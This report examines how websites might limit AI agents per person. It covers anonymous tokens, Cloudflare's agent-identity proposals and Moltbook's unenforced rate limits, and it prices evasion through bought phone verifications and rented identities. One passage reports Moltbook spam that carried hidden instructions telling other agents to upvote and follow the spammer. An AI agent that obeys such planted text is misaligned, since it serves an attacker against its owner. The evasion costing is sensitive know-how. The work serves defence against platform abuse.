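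This helps with counting, because a platform can limit how much each person's agents do without detecting the agents. But a platform that bans agents from voting can't enforce the ban with these credentials, since an agent can vote as its user. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that agents could use separate credentials, which would let sites apply different rules to them. An agent that holds its user's ordinary credential would still have little reason to present the more restricted one.

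Neither the site nor the issuer can tell a rented token from a delegated one. The site can check only that the token is valid, as with a sold or stolen API key, and the issuer knows only that the person collected a normal refill. Any mark that let a site trace the token to its original holder would also remove the holder's anonymity.

The allowance still makes renting more expensive. With *k* = 3 and *k* = 2, and if both conditions hold, someone who wants 1,000 sessions on one site in an epoch has to find at least 200 people willing to sell all their tokens. People have rented out their identities on earlier systems, so the allowance doesn't prevent renting. A limit of one session per person would raise the price further, because sellers would have to give up their own access to the site for the rest of the epoch.

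Porcelli mentions two other possible deterrents. One reveals a token owner's identity after too many uses in the same context, and the other lets a buyer steal the seller's secret, which makes selling risky. Neither is part of Privacy Pass.

### Whether EU wallets have launched on schedule

Every EU member state must offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). As of 5 December, some states have announced that they will miss the deadline. In September, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* reported that Sweden didn't expect to release a wallet before 2028 and that Germany planned to launch on 2 January 2027. Italy, France and Finland were the furthest along at that time, with Croatia a little behind. All four are adapting wallets or apps they already had.

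Romania intends to meet the deadline with a limited test version on 22 December and open the wallet to the public on 14 January, according to Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*. The country expects full certification and all the required functions only in December 2027. A state can therefore launch on time with a wallet that lacks the functions needed for anonymous counting.

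The first version of Germany's EUDI Wallet will let people identify themselves and present credentials, but Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that pseudonymous logins will come later. An issuer for the Clear Human Web needs a pseudonym to count refills, so it couldn't yet serve German users as Porcelli intends, even if it didn't also have to limit each person to one pseudonym.

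## Agent services that act for many people

Many people give tasks to an agent service, a company that runs agents for many customers on its own computers, instead of running an agent themselves. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) mentions Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples. The agents' requests to a website come from the company's computers, so requests for a thousand customers can look the same.

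Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an imaginary assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of the four authorised it. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. Websites used to recognise a returning customer by device, network address and browser, but the customers of an agent service may share all of these.

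### One limit for 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop through the same agent service. Of these, 999 make 10 requests an hour each, or 9,990 in total, and the remaining person also makes 9,990. The shop receives 19,980 requests an hour, half of them for that person.

If the shop sets no limit, this person is hard to notice. The average is only about 20 requests per user, and the shop may not know how many users the service has.

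Now suppose the shop caps the service at 10,000 requests an hour, and everyone's requests arrive evenly mixed. The server has to refuse about half of them. Each ordinary user gets about 5 of their 10 requests through, while the heavy user still gets about 5,000. By trying three times as often, the heavy user can get about 7,500 through, which leaves everyone else with 2 or 3 each. Blocking the service entirely would stop the heavy user, but the shop would lose 999 other customers.

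The shop can't tell its users apart, so it can't limit each one to 10 requests. Such a limit would solve the problem, because the total would be exactly 10,000 and the server would refuse only the heavy user's requests. The same remedy works when one faulty agent drains its creator's shared allowance, because the platform can tell the agents apart.

A cap per service makes more sense for crawlers. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that a crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for the company that operates it, while an agent booking a flight works for whoever asked for it. If a crawler sends too many requests, one company is responsible for all of them.

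In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for an IETF meeting, Google asks for a way to separate the traffic of an agent service's users by pseudonym, without learning who they are, so that sites don't penalise all of them for the actions of a few.

### What a signed request proves

At the same meeting, engineers discussed Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare had announced in May 2025 for showing which service sent a request. It works roughly as follows:

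1. The service generates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own domain.
2. For each request, its software signs a few details, including the website's domain name and an expiry time. It adds the signature to the request.
3. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, looks up the public key and checks the signature.

A copied signature won't work on another website, because the domain name won't match, and it soon expires. This makes it more reliable than the name that software sends with each request, which anyone can fake. Cloudflare also wanted to use such signatures to set a rate limit for each crawler without tracking its network addresses.

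A valid signature proves that someone with the service's private key sent the request. It provides no information about the user, and the same key could sign requests for all 1,000 users in the example. A courier's uniform would be a closer comparison than Browserbase's passport, because a passport identifies one person.

In August 2025, Cloudflare began to classify some services as "signed agents". According to Lee, a signed agent must be generally directed by end users, run on infrastructure that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

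Some of these services have other businesses as customers, which adds another company between the user and the website. If a travel company runs its assistant in Browserbase's remote browsers, an airline may see only Browserbase's signature. Google's slides describe being able to see the whole chain of companies as something that would be nice to have in the future. Separate signatures can reveal part of the chain. For example, Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Cloudflare's remote browser service but signs with its own key. If a travel company did the same, the airline could set a limit for that company, but it still couldn't limit a single traveller.

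### Cloudflare's four levels of user identity

On 5 November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), by Bryan Becker, set out a broader proposal based on what he calls the Intermediation Principle. This principle is that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation" (quoted by Rijo). A shop should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a customer who sends an agent, just as if the customer had visited directly. The agent and the company that operates it should be accountable too, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things in parallel.

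Becker argues that once most traffic comes from agents, sites will no longer be able to block intermediaries and ask people to switch them off, as some do with VPNs. The post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when it might exceed human traffic.

The framework lets a site decide how much it needs to know about the user, depending on the risk. The last column below applies each level to a site that wants to limit its visitors.

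| Level | What the site receives | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No user identifier | The whole service |
| Session | An identifier for one agent's session | One session |
| Account | A stable identifier from the service or a third party | One account, across sessions |
| Unique | A third-party identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | One person, if the third party gives each person only one |

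If the shop in the example allows 10 requests per session, the heavy user can make 9,990 requests by opening 999 sessions. An account identifier prevents this unless the person opens more accounts with the service. The unique level can stop extra accounts too, but sites could then compare records unless each site received a different nullifier. The framework also allows for anonymous tokens.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, are developing the framework through a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which Cloudflare announced. Biometric Update reports that they are forming a working group of agent builders, payment companies, identity-checking companies and others. The coalition intends to examine existing protocols and take well-defined problems to the IETF. Rijo points out that it hasn't named its members or published a timetable. The coalition is still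 only planning to write standards, and sites can't yet rely on services to send these identifiers.

### What the site has to trust the service to do

If the service issues the account identifiers, the site has to trust the service to give each customer only one and not to issue a new one after the site blocks that customer. If the limit is 10 requests an hour per identifier, a dishonest service could give the heavy user 500 identifiers and let that person make 5,000 requests an hour, all with valid signatures. An honest service causes the same problem if it lets people open many accounts with only an email address.

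The site also has to trust the service to act on complaints. Under Cloudflare's proposal, a site would report an abusive user, and the service would have to deal with that user so that the site doesn't need to block everyone who uses the service. Email providers already handle spam reports similarly. Google's slides suggest that services have a reason to cooperate, because bad users damage a service's reputation with the sites it visits.

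But services also earn money from heavy users and want to make their agents easy to use, so they will probably cooperate only if losing access to websites would hurt their business more than cooperating would. Cloudflare can apply some pressure through BotBase, its directory of bots and agents. According to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, a service that abuses trust loses its verified status. Cloudflare also plans to require evidence that services hold their users accountable before it verifies them.

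A site can protect itself with a second, higher cap on the whole service. In the example, a limit of 12,000 requests an hour would cover the 1,000 users' 10 requests each, while 500 invented identifiers could add only about 2,000 requests in total. The site would have to raise this cap as the service gained real users, and it would usually have to rely on the service's own count of them.

### One person with several services

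Account identifiers from different services don't show whether two accounts belong to the same person. Someone who uses three services can therefore have three allowances, or 30 requests an hour in the example, even if no service does anything wrong.

An identifier from a third party could prevent this if every service passed it on. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Cloudflare announced an identity that a user can assign to several agents, although the user can remain pseudonymous. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes this identity as optional. A person who wants a second allowance could leave it off one of their agents, unless the site refused agents without it.

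The unique level should count a person once across all services if the site accepts only one issuer. World ID, one possible issuer, has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person, according to Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity.

### Acting against one account on the site

A site that requires visitors to log in can avoid much of this by counting its own accounts. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets a site do this by converting the username at login into a code that is always the same for that username on that site. Cloudflare doesn't store the username, and the code differs from one site to another. If the heavy user in the example is logged in to the shop, the shop can write a firewall rule against that user's code without affecting the other 999.

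The code comes from the shop's own login, so it doesn't depend on the agent service being honest. It also stays the same if the customer switches from Muse to dots or visits the site without an agent, so someone with one shop account and three agent services counts once. But someone with 20 shop accounts has 20 codes, and people who read pages without logging in have none. Cloudflare argues that creating credible new accounts is much harder for an attacker than changing network addresses. How much harder depends on what the site asks for at sign-up.

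According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the feature is in early access for companies that pay for Cloudflare's enterprise bot management. Sites must switch it on, and Cloudflare charges nothing extra for a limited period. A site can count its own accounts without the feature, since its server already knows which account is logged in, but the feature lets Cloudflare refuse requests before they reach that server.

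### Cloudflare's commercial interest

Cloudflare sells bot protection to websites and development tools to companies that build agents, so it can profit from both sides of the arrangement it proposes. It also supplied Web Bot Auth, the foundation for systems that Visa and Mastercard use to help shops recognise agents. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that shops rely on networks such as Cloudflare to verify agents' signatures.

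Other companies can also check a Web Bot Auth signature, but Cloudflare decides which services appear on its list of trusted agents. To be listed, services have to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and they can lose their place if their traffic drops. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the signatures a good building block but criticises the list as centralised gatekeeping.

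Tools for Humanity also has an interest, because World ID is one of the identifiers that would meet the framework's highest level. These commercial interests are a better reason to doubt that sites need these particular companies to solve the problem than to doubt that the problem exists. Google described it more than a year earlier, though its slides came from reCAPTCHA, which also sells protection against bots.

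### How businesses treat their customers' agents

Businesses haven't settled on a common policy. Manic (2026), in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, reports that three businesses each took a different approach in October to agents that do things their customers wouldn't do themselves. Many sites have locked agents out, according to Sada, whose company sells an alternative to such blocks. Sada named Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase. A block is an understandable choice for a bank that can't tell which customer is behind a request.

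Blocking agents may turn away more customers as more people use them. In a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, released on 2 November, 68% reported using an agent for a personal task at least once a week. Signicat, which sells digital identity services, found that 95% of European financial providers plan to support applications that authorised agents start for customers. Biometric Update, which reports both surveys, adds that providers still worry about confirming that the customer authorised the application.

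Some sites may prefer a partial block. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's customers can choose to block an agent only on pages with advertising, so a newspaper could protect its advertising income and still let agents manage subscriptions.

### Agents that run on the user's own computer

These arrangements depend on a company that runs the agents and can take responsibility for its users. OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent designed to run locally, has no such company to sign its requests, issue an identifier or receive complaints. Its requests can come from the user's home connection and browser, so they may be hard for a website to distinguish from the user's own. Becker's post mainly covers agents on remote computers and treats local ones separately.

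A site can fairly easily limit an agent that runs on an ordinary user's own device, because it can count requests from that device or network address without restricting other people. This is harder when one person runs 50 agents and sends their requests through 50 rented addresses, because each agent may then look like a separate visitor.

A site can't solve this by requiring signatures from everyone, because ordinary browsers don't send them. Local agents, such as Block's Goose, can use Web Bot Auth. But if every copy of an open-source agent contained the same private key, anyone could extract it and sign as that agent. If each user created a separate key, one person could create a thousand keys. A single person's agent would also be unlikely to send enough traffic to qualify for Cloudflare's list.

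Becker warns that if sites restrict well-behaved agents too much, people will switch to ones that ignore the rules. This argument suits a company that sells tools to agent builders, but the incentive is real. If a shop allows 10 requests an hour through an agent service but doesn't limit visitors who appear to be human, a heavy user has a good reason to install a local agent. Requiring a login or a personhood credential for costly actions would remove much of the local agent's advantage, since the shop could apply the same limit wherever the agent runs.

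## What happened on Moltbook with and without enforced limits

Within days of opening, Moltbook published limits on how many agents a person could claim and how often each agent could post. Its server didn't reliably enforce the posting limits. One campaign made 4,999 posts in a minute, although the rules allowed each agent only one every half hour. Several research teams collected data from the first weeks, so we can compare the rules with what the agents did.

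### Launch and claiming

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched Moltbook in late January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Many of its agents run on OpenClaw. Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) counted 6,159 agents that together wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments in the first three and a half days, up to 31 January.

At first, a person could claim an agent just by posting on X. Moltbook later added a step before the post, in which the person confirms an email address and receives a login for managing the agent. Moltbook's stated rule was one bot per X account, which it presented as a protection against spam, although one person can easily create several X accounts.

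This rule could restrict only agents that someone had claimed. Moltbook instructed every agent to get claimed, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan et al., 2026) describes the link to a human as optional.

### The open database and the restart

On 31 January, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's public code contained a database key, and that no rules restricted what someone with that key could do. The database held 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and the API keys of 1.5 million agents. Moltbook closed the last known gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

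The database listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents. Wiz found no rate limit on registration, so a simple loop could register millions of agents. It also found that humans could post as agents by sending an ordinary request.

The open database also undermined any limit per agent. Someone who copied all 1.5 million keys could have used every agent's allowance, or 72 million posts a day at one post per half hour. If the limits were checked only in the API, someone could have avoided them altogether by writing directly to the database.

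Moltbook took the site offline and reset every API key, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Owners then had to give their agents new keys before the agents could post again. The site returned on 3 February after about 44 hours, according to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Li puts the start of the shutdown at 17:35 UTC on 31 January in one place and on 1 February in another. The later date fits better, because agents were still posting on the evening of 31 January and the earlier date would make the shutdown 68 hours long.

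### Whether a typical owner had 88 agents

Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each, and Wiz concluded that the platform was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". The average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because a few people could register huge numbers of agents. Gal Nagli, who investigated the database for Wiz, reported registering 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news article. If the 1.5 million includes those accounts, one person registered a third of the total, and everyone else averaged about 59.

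The total may also include agents that nobody claimed. If each of the 17,000 owners had claimed exactly one agent, as the rule required, the other 1,483,000 agents would have had no recorded owner, but dividing total agents by owners would still give 88.

Later data fit this explanation fairly well. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 108,490 agent profiles between 27 January and 9 March. These profiles were linked to 106,916 X accounts, only eight of which had more than one agent. Moltbook therefore seems to have enforced its rule of one agent per X account almost without exception, at least for agents active enough for the researchers to find.

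Zerhoudi and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that Moltbook had no bot farms. Under the rule of one claimed agent per X account, someone who wanted 50 claimed agents needed 50 X accounts and would appear in the data as 50 separate owners. Many of the X accounts look disposable. The median account had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a biography.

Li examined 18,651 owner accounts from the first two weeks and found that 30.9% had no followers and another 20.5% had fewer than ten. Li calls the accounts without followers "burner" accounts, although an old X account that its owner never used would look the same.

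The agents' names are better evidence that some people ran many agents. Among 22,020 early agents, Li found 6,823 in groups of three or more that shared a name apart from a number or a common ending. The largest group had 167 agents named coalition_node. These probably had one creator, whereas unrelated people might choose a name like "Gpt", which 125 agents shared.

The 88-to-1 ratio is therefore good evidence that Moltbook didn't limit registration. It is weak evidence of how many agents a typical owner ran, and it may be too high for most owners and far too low for a few.

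### What the published limits would allow

Moltbook published its rules in files that agents download, and most of the limits can be dated from copies of these files. MuleRun's *moltbook* (2026), a copy with a version stamp of 30 January, lists limits of one post per 30 minutes and 50 comments an hour. Smithery's *moltbook* lists the same limits but is undated. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived versions of the files and found that a limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart, appeared on 31 January.

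The daily limit later became 50 comments. This limit appears in *Moltbook*, a copy of the platform's instructions on ClawHub, which is a directory of instructions for OpenClaw agents. The copy probably predates 5 February, when Moltbook shortened the check-in interval, because it still gives the old interval of four hours or more. A newer copy on ClawHub, *moltbook*, describes features introduced around 1 March. It keeps the limits of one post per 30 minutes and 50 comments a day, and states that the server counts requests against each API key.

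| Published | Limit | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 January | One post per 30 minutes | Not on 31 January |
| 31 January | 100 comments a day, later 50, at least 20 seconds apart | Not on 5 February |
| Probably by 5 February | One agent per X account | Almost always, for claimed agents |
| 8 February | Three posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | Not strictly for posts, unclear for comments |
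| By 25 February | A maths challenge before a post appears | Apparently, though agents could solve it |

Even if Moltbook had enforced its limits perfectly, an owner with many agents could have posted and commented far more than an owner with one. Each agent could have made one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, and 50 comments a day. An owner with 88 agents could therefore have made 88 × 48 = 4,224 posts and 88 × 50 = 4,400 comments a day. If Moltbook had counted requests against the owner instead of the API key, both owners would have had the same allowance.

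The newer ClawHub copy limits agents to one post every two hours and a total of 20 comments during their first 24 hours, after which they get the full allowance. For 88 new agents, this reduces the first-day total to 1,056 posts and 1,760 comments.

Neither ClawHub copy lists a separate limit on votes. The newer one limits all requests that change data to 30 a minute, which would allow one agent to cast 43,200 votes a day. The published limits therefore protected much less against inflated votes than against floods of posts.

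### Floods on 31 January and 5 February

In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs searched 228,684 Moltbook posts for malicious content and found two spam campaigns on 31 January. Both came from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled. The larger campaign began with a single test post at 04:24 UTC, followed by 199 posts in one minute at 15:49 and 4,999 in one minute at 16:06. A single agent posting once every half hour would have needed 104 days to make those 4,999 posts.

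The limit of one post per 30 minutes was probably public by then, since it appears in MuleRun's copy from the day before. Perhaps the server didn't check it, or checked thousands of simultaneous requests before counting any of them. The spammer could also have bypassed the API, and any limit it enforced, by writing directly to the database, which Moltbook didn't secure until that night.

Together the two campaigns produced 7,179 posts, about a sixth of the nearly 43,000 that Li estimates Moltbook received each day at the time. The smaller campaign also included hidden instructions for other agents to vote for the spammer's posts and follow the accounts that posted them. If this works, a spammer can gain votes from agents that belong to different people, which no limit on agents per person would prevent.

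A larger flood came on 5 February, after Moltbook had secured the database and reset the keys. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) had written 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected up to then, or 32.4%. At least 118,199 of these came on 5 February, an average of almost 30,000 per account. The published limit at the time was 100 comments a day or fewer. Even the 20-second minimum gap between comments would have held each account to 4,320 a day, so the server can't have been enforcing either limit on these accounts.

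Other accounts broke the limits too. One called ClaudeOpenBot wrote 8,337 comments in about 10 hours that day, when the 20-second gap would have allowed 1,800. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no change in overall activity when the daily comment limit appeared on 31 January, which is consistent with Moltbook publishing the limit without enforcing it.

Li believes that one person controlled all four accounts. On 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. However, their comments varied more than those of ordinary agents, which Li acknowledges could mean that several people were involved. A shared script with varied prompts would also explain both findings.

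The 32% is a share of the comments that Li collected. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone, more than the 3.86 million that Li reports for the whole fortnight. On either count, the four accounts' 131,399 known comments were only about 3% of the total, though the accounts may have written many others that Li didn't collect.

Enforcing the limits could have prevented a lot of harm even without a better way to identify people. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten accounts wrote 141,258 toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments in about 40 days, a fifth of all such content in their sample. Under limits of 48 posts and 50 comments a day, they could have written at most 39,200, or 72% fewer. The people behind them could have made up the difference only by using at least 27 more accounts.

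### What ended the comment flood

After 5 February, the four accounts' share of comments in Li's data fell from 32.1% in the initial period to 0.5% in the following days. Li attributes the drop to "platform intervention" in the abstract but never says what the intervention was.

The shutdown and the key reset can't be the direct cause, because both were over two days before the flood. Moltbook may have blocked the accounts or begun to enforce its comment limit. It may also have introduced its maths challenge around this time, since 10a Labs dates that to early February. Or the operator may have stopped, and Li at one point describes the scripts as "shutting down".

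Li's method of collecting comments also changed at the same time. Up to 5 February, Li tried to collect every comment, but after that mostly collected them from posts with many comments. The later period added only about 41,000 comments to the data. The four accounts had mainly targeted new posts with few votes, so the later sample could easily have missed their comments.

Even if these accounts did stop, the people behind them may have continued under other names. In Li's full data, 174,282 comments (39%) have no author name. A fall in four accounts' activity is good evidence that those accounts had stopped flooding the site, but weaker evidence that the people behind them had stopped.

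Moltbook also published a daily comment limit on 31 January, was offline from about 1 to 3 February, reset every key, and set stricter limits for new agents on 8 February, all while public interest was fading. Each of these could have reduced activity, so it isn't possible to tell from the total alone which of them caused a fall. To measure the effect of one limit, Moltbook would have had to introduce it separately or apply it to a random half of accounts.

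On 5 February, the day of the flood, Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, which probably increased activity. An agent that followed this instruction went from 6 visits a day to 48, so some of that day's comments may have come from ordinary agents doing what Moltbook told them to do.

Li mainly wanted to separate agents acting on a schedule from agents that humans were prompting. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores well above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced, which put 15.3% of agents in the first group and 54.8% in the second.

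This method can't reliably tell a human from a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues found similarly irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, but many of those agents' actions came less than a second apart, so they concluded that scripts were sending them in batches. The distinction matters less for limits per person than for Li's question, because a creator who floods a site uses the same capacity whether a script or a language model writes the comments.

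### Limits on new agents and maths challenges

On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the average number of actions on an agent's first day then fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96. They take this as evidence that hard limits work.

The figures give reasons to doubt that the limit caused most of the fall. The average number of first-day posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. An average of 3.57 is impossible if no agent can post more than three times, so the server can't have enforced that limit strictly. If the remaining actions were comments, comments fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments could have restrained the heaviest commenters, but it wouldn't explain why agents almost stopped commenting.

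The new agents may simply have been different. The comment flood happened in the week before the change. A few days after the change, Moltbook received almost 150,000 posts and fewer than 10,000 comments in one day. Many posts from that period were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, and agents built to send such messages would have written few comments under any rules.

The maths challenge is a better example of enforcement, because the server hides a post or comment until the agent that wrote it solves a problem. Each problem is a short story, often about lobsters, with stray symbols and broken words. In one example, a lobster swims at 20 metres and slows by five, so the answer is 15. The agent has five minutes to reply, and Moltbook suspends accounts that fail ten times in a row. Trusted agents and administrators are exempt.

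Zerhoudi and colleagues date the challenge to 25 February, when it first appeared in Moltbook's instructions. But in their data, 10.9% of posts from the week before had failed verification. The challenge must have existed by then, which supports 10a Labs' earlier date.

After 25 February, attempted posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the challenge failed to reduce spam. However, the share of posts that passed the challenge fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and most of the others stayed hidden, so the number that passed rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day.

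The challenge doesn't show whether two agents belong to the same person. As with Douceur's puzzles, someone who can solve one can solve another for the next account. 10a Labs notes that a language model can do it, and the agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) had only a few lines of instructions, which were to remove the symbols, find the two numbers and do the calculation. The challenge stops simple scripts and adds a little work to each post, but a creator with 88 agents only has to solve the puzzle for each of them.

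Some agents still far exceeded the posting limit over longer periods. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* describes one that made 10,235 posts in Moltbook's first 60 days, when the limit would have allowed 2,880. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports another that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, nearly nine times the 720 the limit would have allowed. These agents may have made many of their posts during the early floods, so the totals don't show when Moltbook began to enforce the limit consistently, if it ever did.

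Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote its check-in instructions to tell agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Posts then fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. The instruction was only a request, which owners could ignore, although Zerhoudi and colleagues list it among the hard constraints. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal after the surge in late February, but it still suggests that a request can reduce ordinary traffic considerably.

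### Moltbook since Meta bought it

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI research division. By then the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, almost twice the number Wiz had found. This growth suggests that registration remained easy after the breach.

Far fewer agents have ever posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 active agents between the launch and 6 October. They wrote 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments. About half of the stored comments were on 0.8% of posts, which spam accounts had flooded with repetitive replies.

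Weekly active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 and have since fallen by more than 90%. By October, Moltbook was receiving roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents were becoming active daily. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that they captured about 85% of new posts from June onwards, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

The newer ClawHub copy is the best guide to Moltbook's rules under Meta. It keeps the limit of one bot per X account and the limits per API key, and requires both an email address and an X post to claim an agent. It has no date, and Meta may have changed the rules since. Together, 209 agents could make 10,000 posts a day without any of them breaking the published limit, so the lower traffic doesn't show that these limits now work.

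## How people exceed per-person limits, and how far a platform's cap reaches

Someone who wants more agents than a platform allows has to appear to be several people, and each extra identity costs something. Under a cap of *k* agents per identity, running *n* agents takes *n* ÷ *k* identities, rounded up. If each identity costs *p*:

*cost of n agents = (n ÷ k, rounded up) × p*

A person who wants to run 1,000 agents under a cap of five per identity needs 200 identities. These cost $50 in total at $0.25 each, or $4,000 at $20 each. Lowering the cap to one agent raises the totals to $250 and $20,000. When identities are cheap, even a cap of one is cheap to evade, so the platform gains more from tying accounts to identities that cost more to obtain than from lowering the cap.

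Suspensions add to the cost because the person has to replace the identities they lose. If a platform suspends 100 of the 200 identities each month, the monthly replacements cost $25 at the lower price and $2,000 at the higher one.

Whether these costs deter someone depends on how much they expect to earn from the agents. The seller who expects $10,000 from a top ranking could pay even the higher price for 1,000 votes, while a spammer who expects to earn $100 could afford only the cheap identities.

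### What a verified account costs

Phone numbers probably have the best price data of any anchor. Most large platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, and vendors sell the use of numbers that can receive it. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these vendors' prices daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduces the index.

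The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index takes its prices from a few of these. The team, quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, says the chosen vendors make their price and stock data freely available and sell verifications of similar quality to the others'.

The prices below are averages for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies them to the example of 1,000 agents under a cap of five.

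| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $986 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $648 |
| United States | $0.26 | $52 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $20 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $16 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Those high prices do little to protect a platform that accepts numbers from every country, because buyers can choose the cheapest. Vendors can also keep prices low because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, which spreads its cost over many sales.

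Phone verification for an X account cost $0.10 on average worldwide. Moltbook allows one agent per X account, so verifying enough accounts to claim 1,000 agents would have cost about $100.

These prices don't cover the work of creating and running the accounts, and some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business service, and many platforms block them, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. At a 21% success rate, a buyer who had to pay for every attempt would spend about $1.24 per account instead of $0.26. Blocking virtual numbers can therefore make evasion several times more expensive without requiring anything new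 from most honest users.

A person can buy the results of many accounts without owning any. A 2022 study that the university cites found that a buyer could get 200 fake comments on a typical social media post for about ten euros. The seller supplies the accounts, so the platform's cap doesn't limit the buyer.

### Renting people's identities

If a platform requires proof that each account belongs to a different person, evaders may have to recruit other people. The best-documented example is Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traced Idena's accounts up to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, though the paper's findings are unflattering to it.

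Idena gave each verified person an account that earned cryptocurrency. To stay verified, everyone had to take a test at the same moment, every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each of which involved choosing the order of pictures that told a story. This met Douceur's condition that everyone take the test at once, and few people could pass the test for even two accounts. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the period studied, although current AI models may be able to solve such puzzles.

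Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money cancelled the account's verified status. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could withdraw the money right after the sale.

Operators therefore paid people to take each test, while keeping the keys and collecting the rewards themselves. One operator in Russia reported finding more than 500 people, and one in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts. An operator in Egypt shared images of children taking part.

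The payments could be very small. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that the median wage is $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, and that each test takes roughly 15 minutes. At those wages, an operator would pay each person between $0.18 and $0.55 per test, while an account typically earned between $2 and $14. Renting 200 people would cost between $36 and $110 per test, and the operator would also have to recruit them.

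By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Ohlhaver and colleagues based these figures on the 31 groups that had ever held more than 100 accounts. The accounts in each group acted at the same moment and sent their earnings to one place, which suggests that the operator held their keys. Transfers between groups showed that some groups shared an operator. This method can't show what each participant knew or agreed to, and some may have handed over their keys willingly. Whether they consented makes no difference to a per-person cap, because one operator still controlled many identities.

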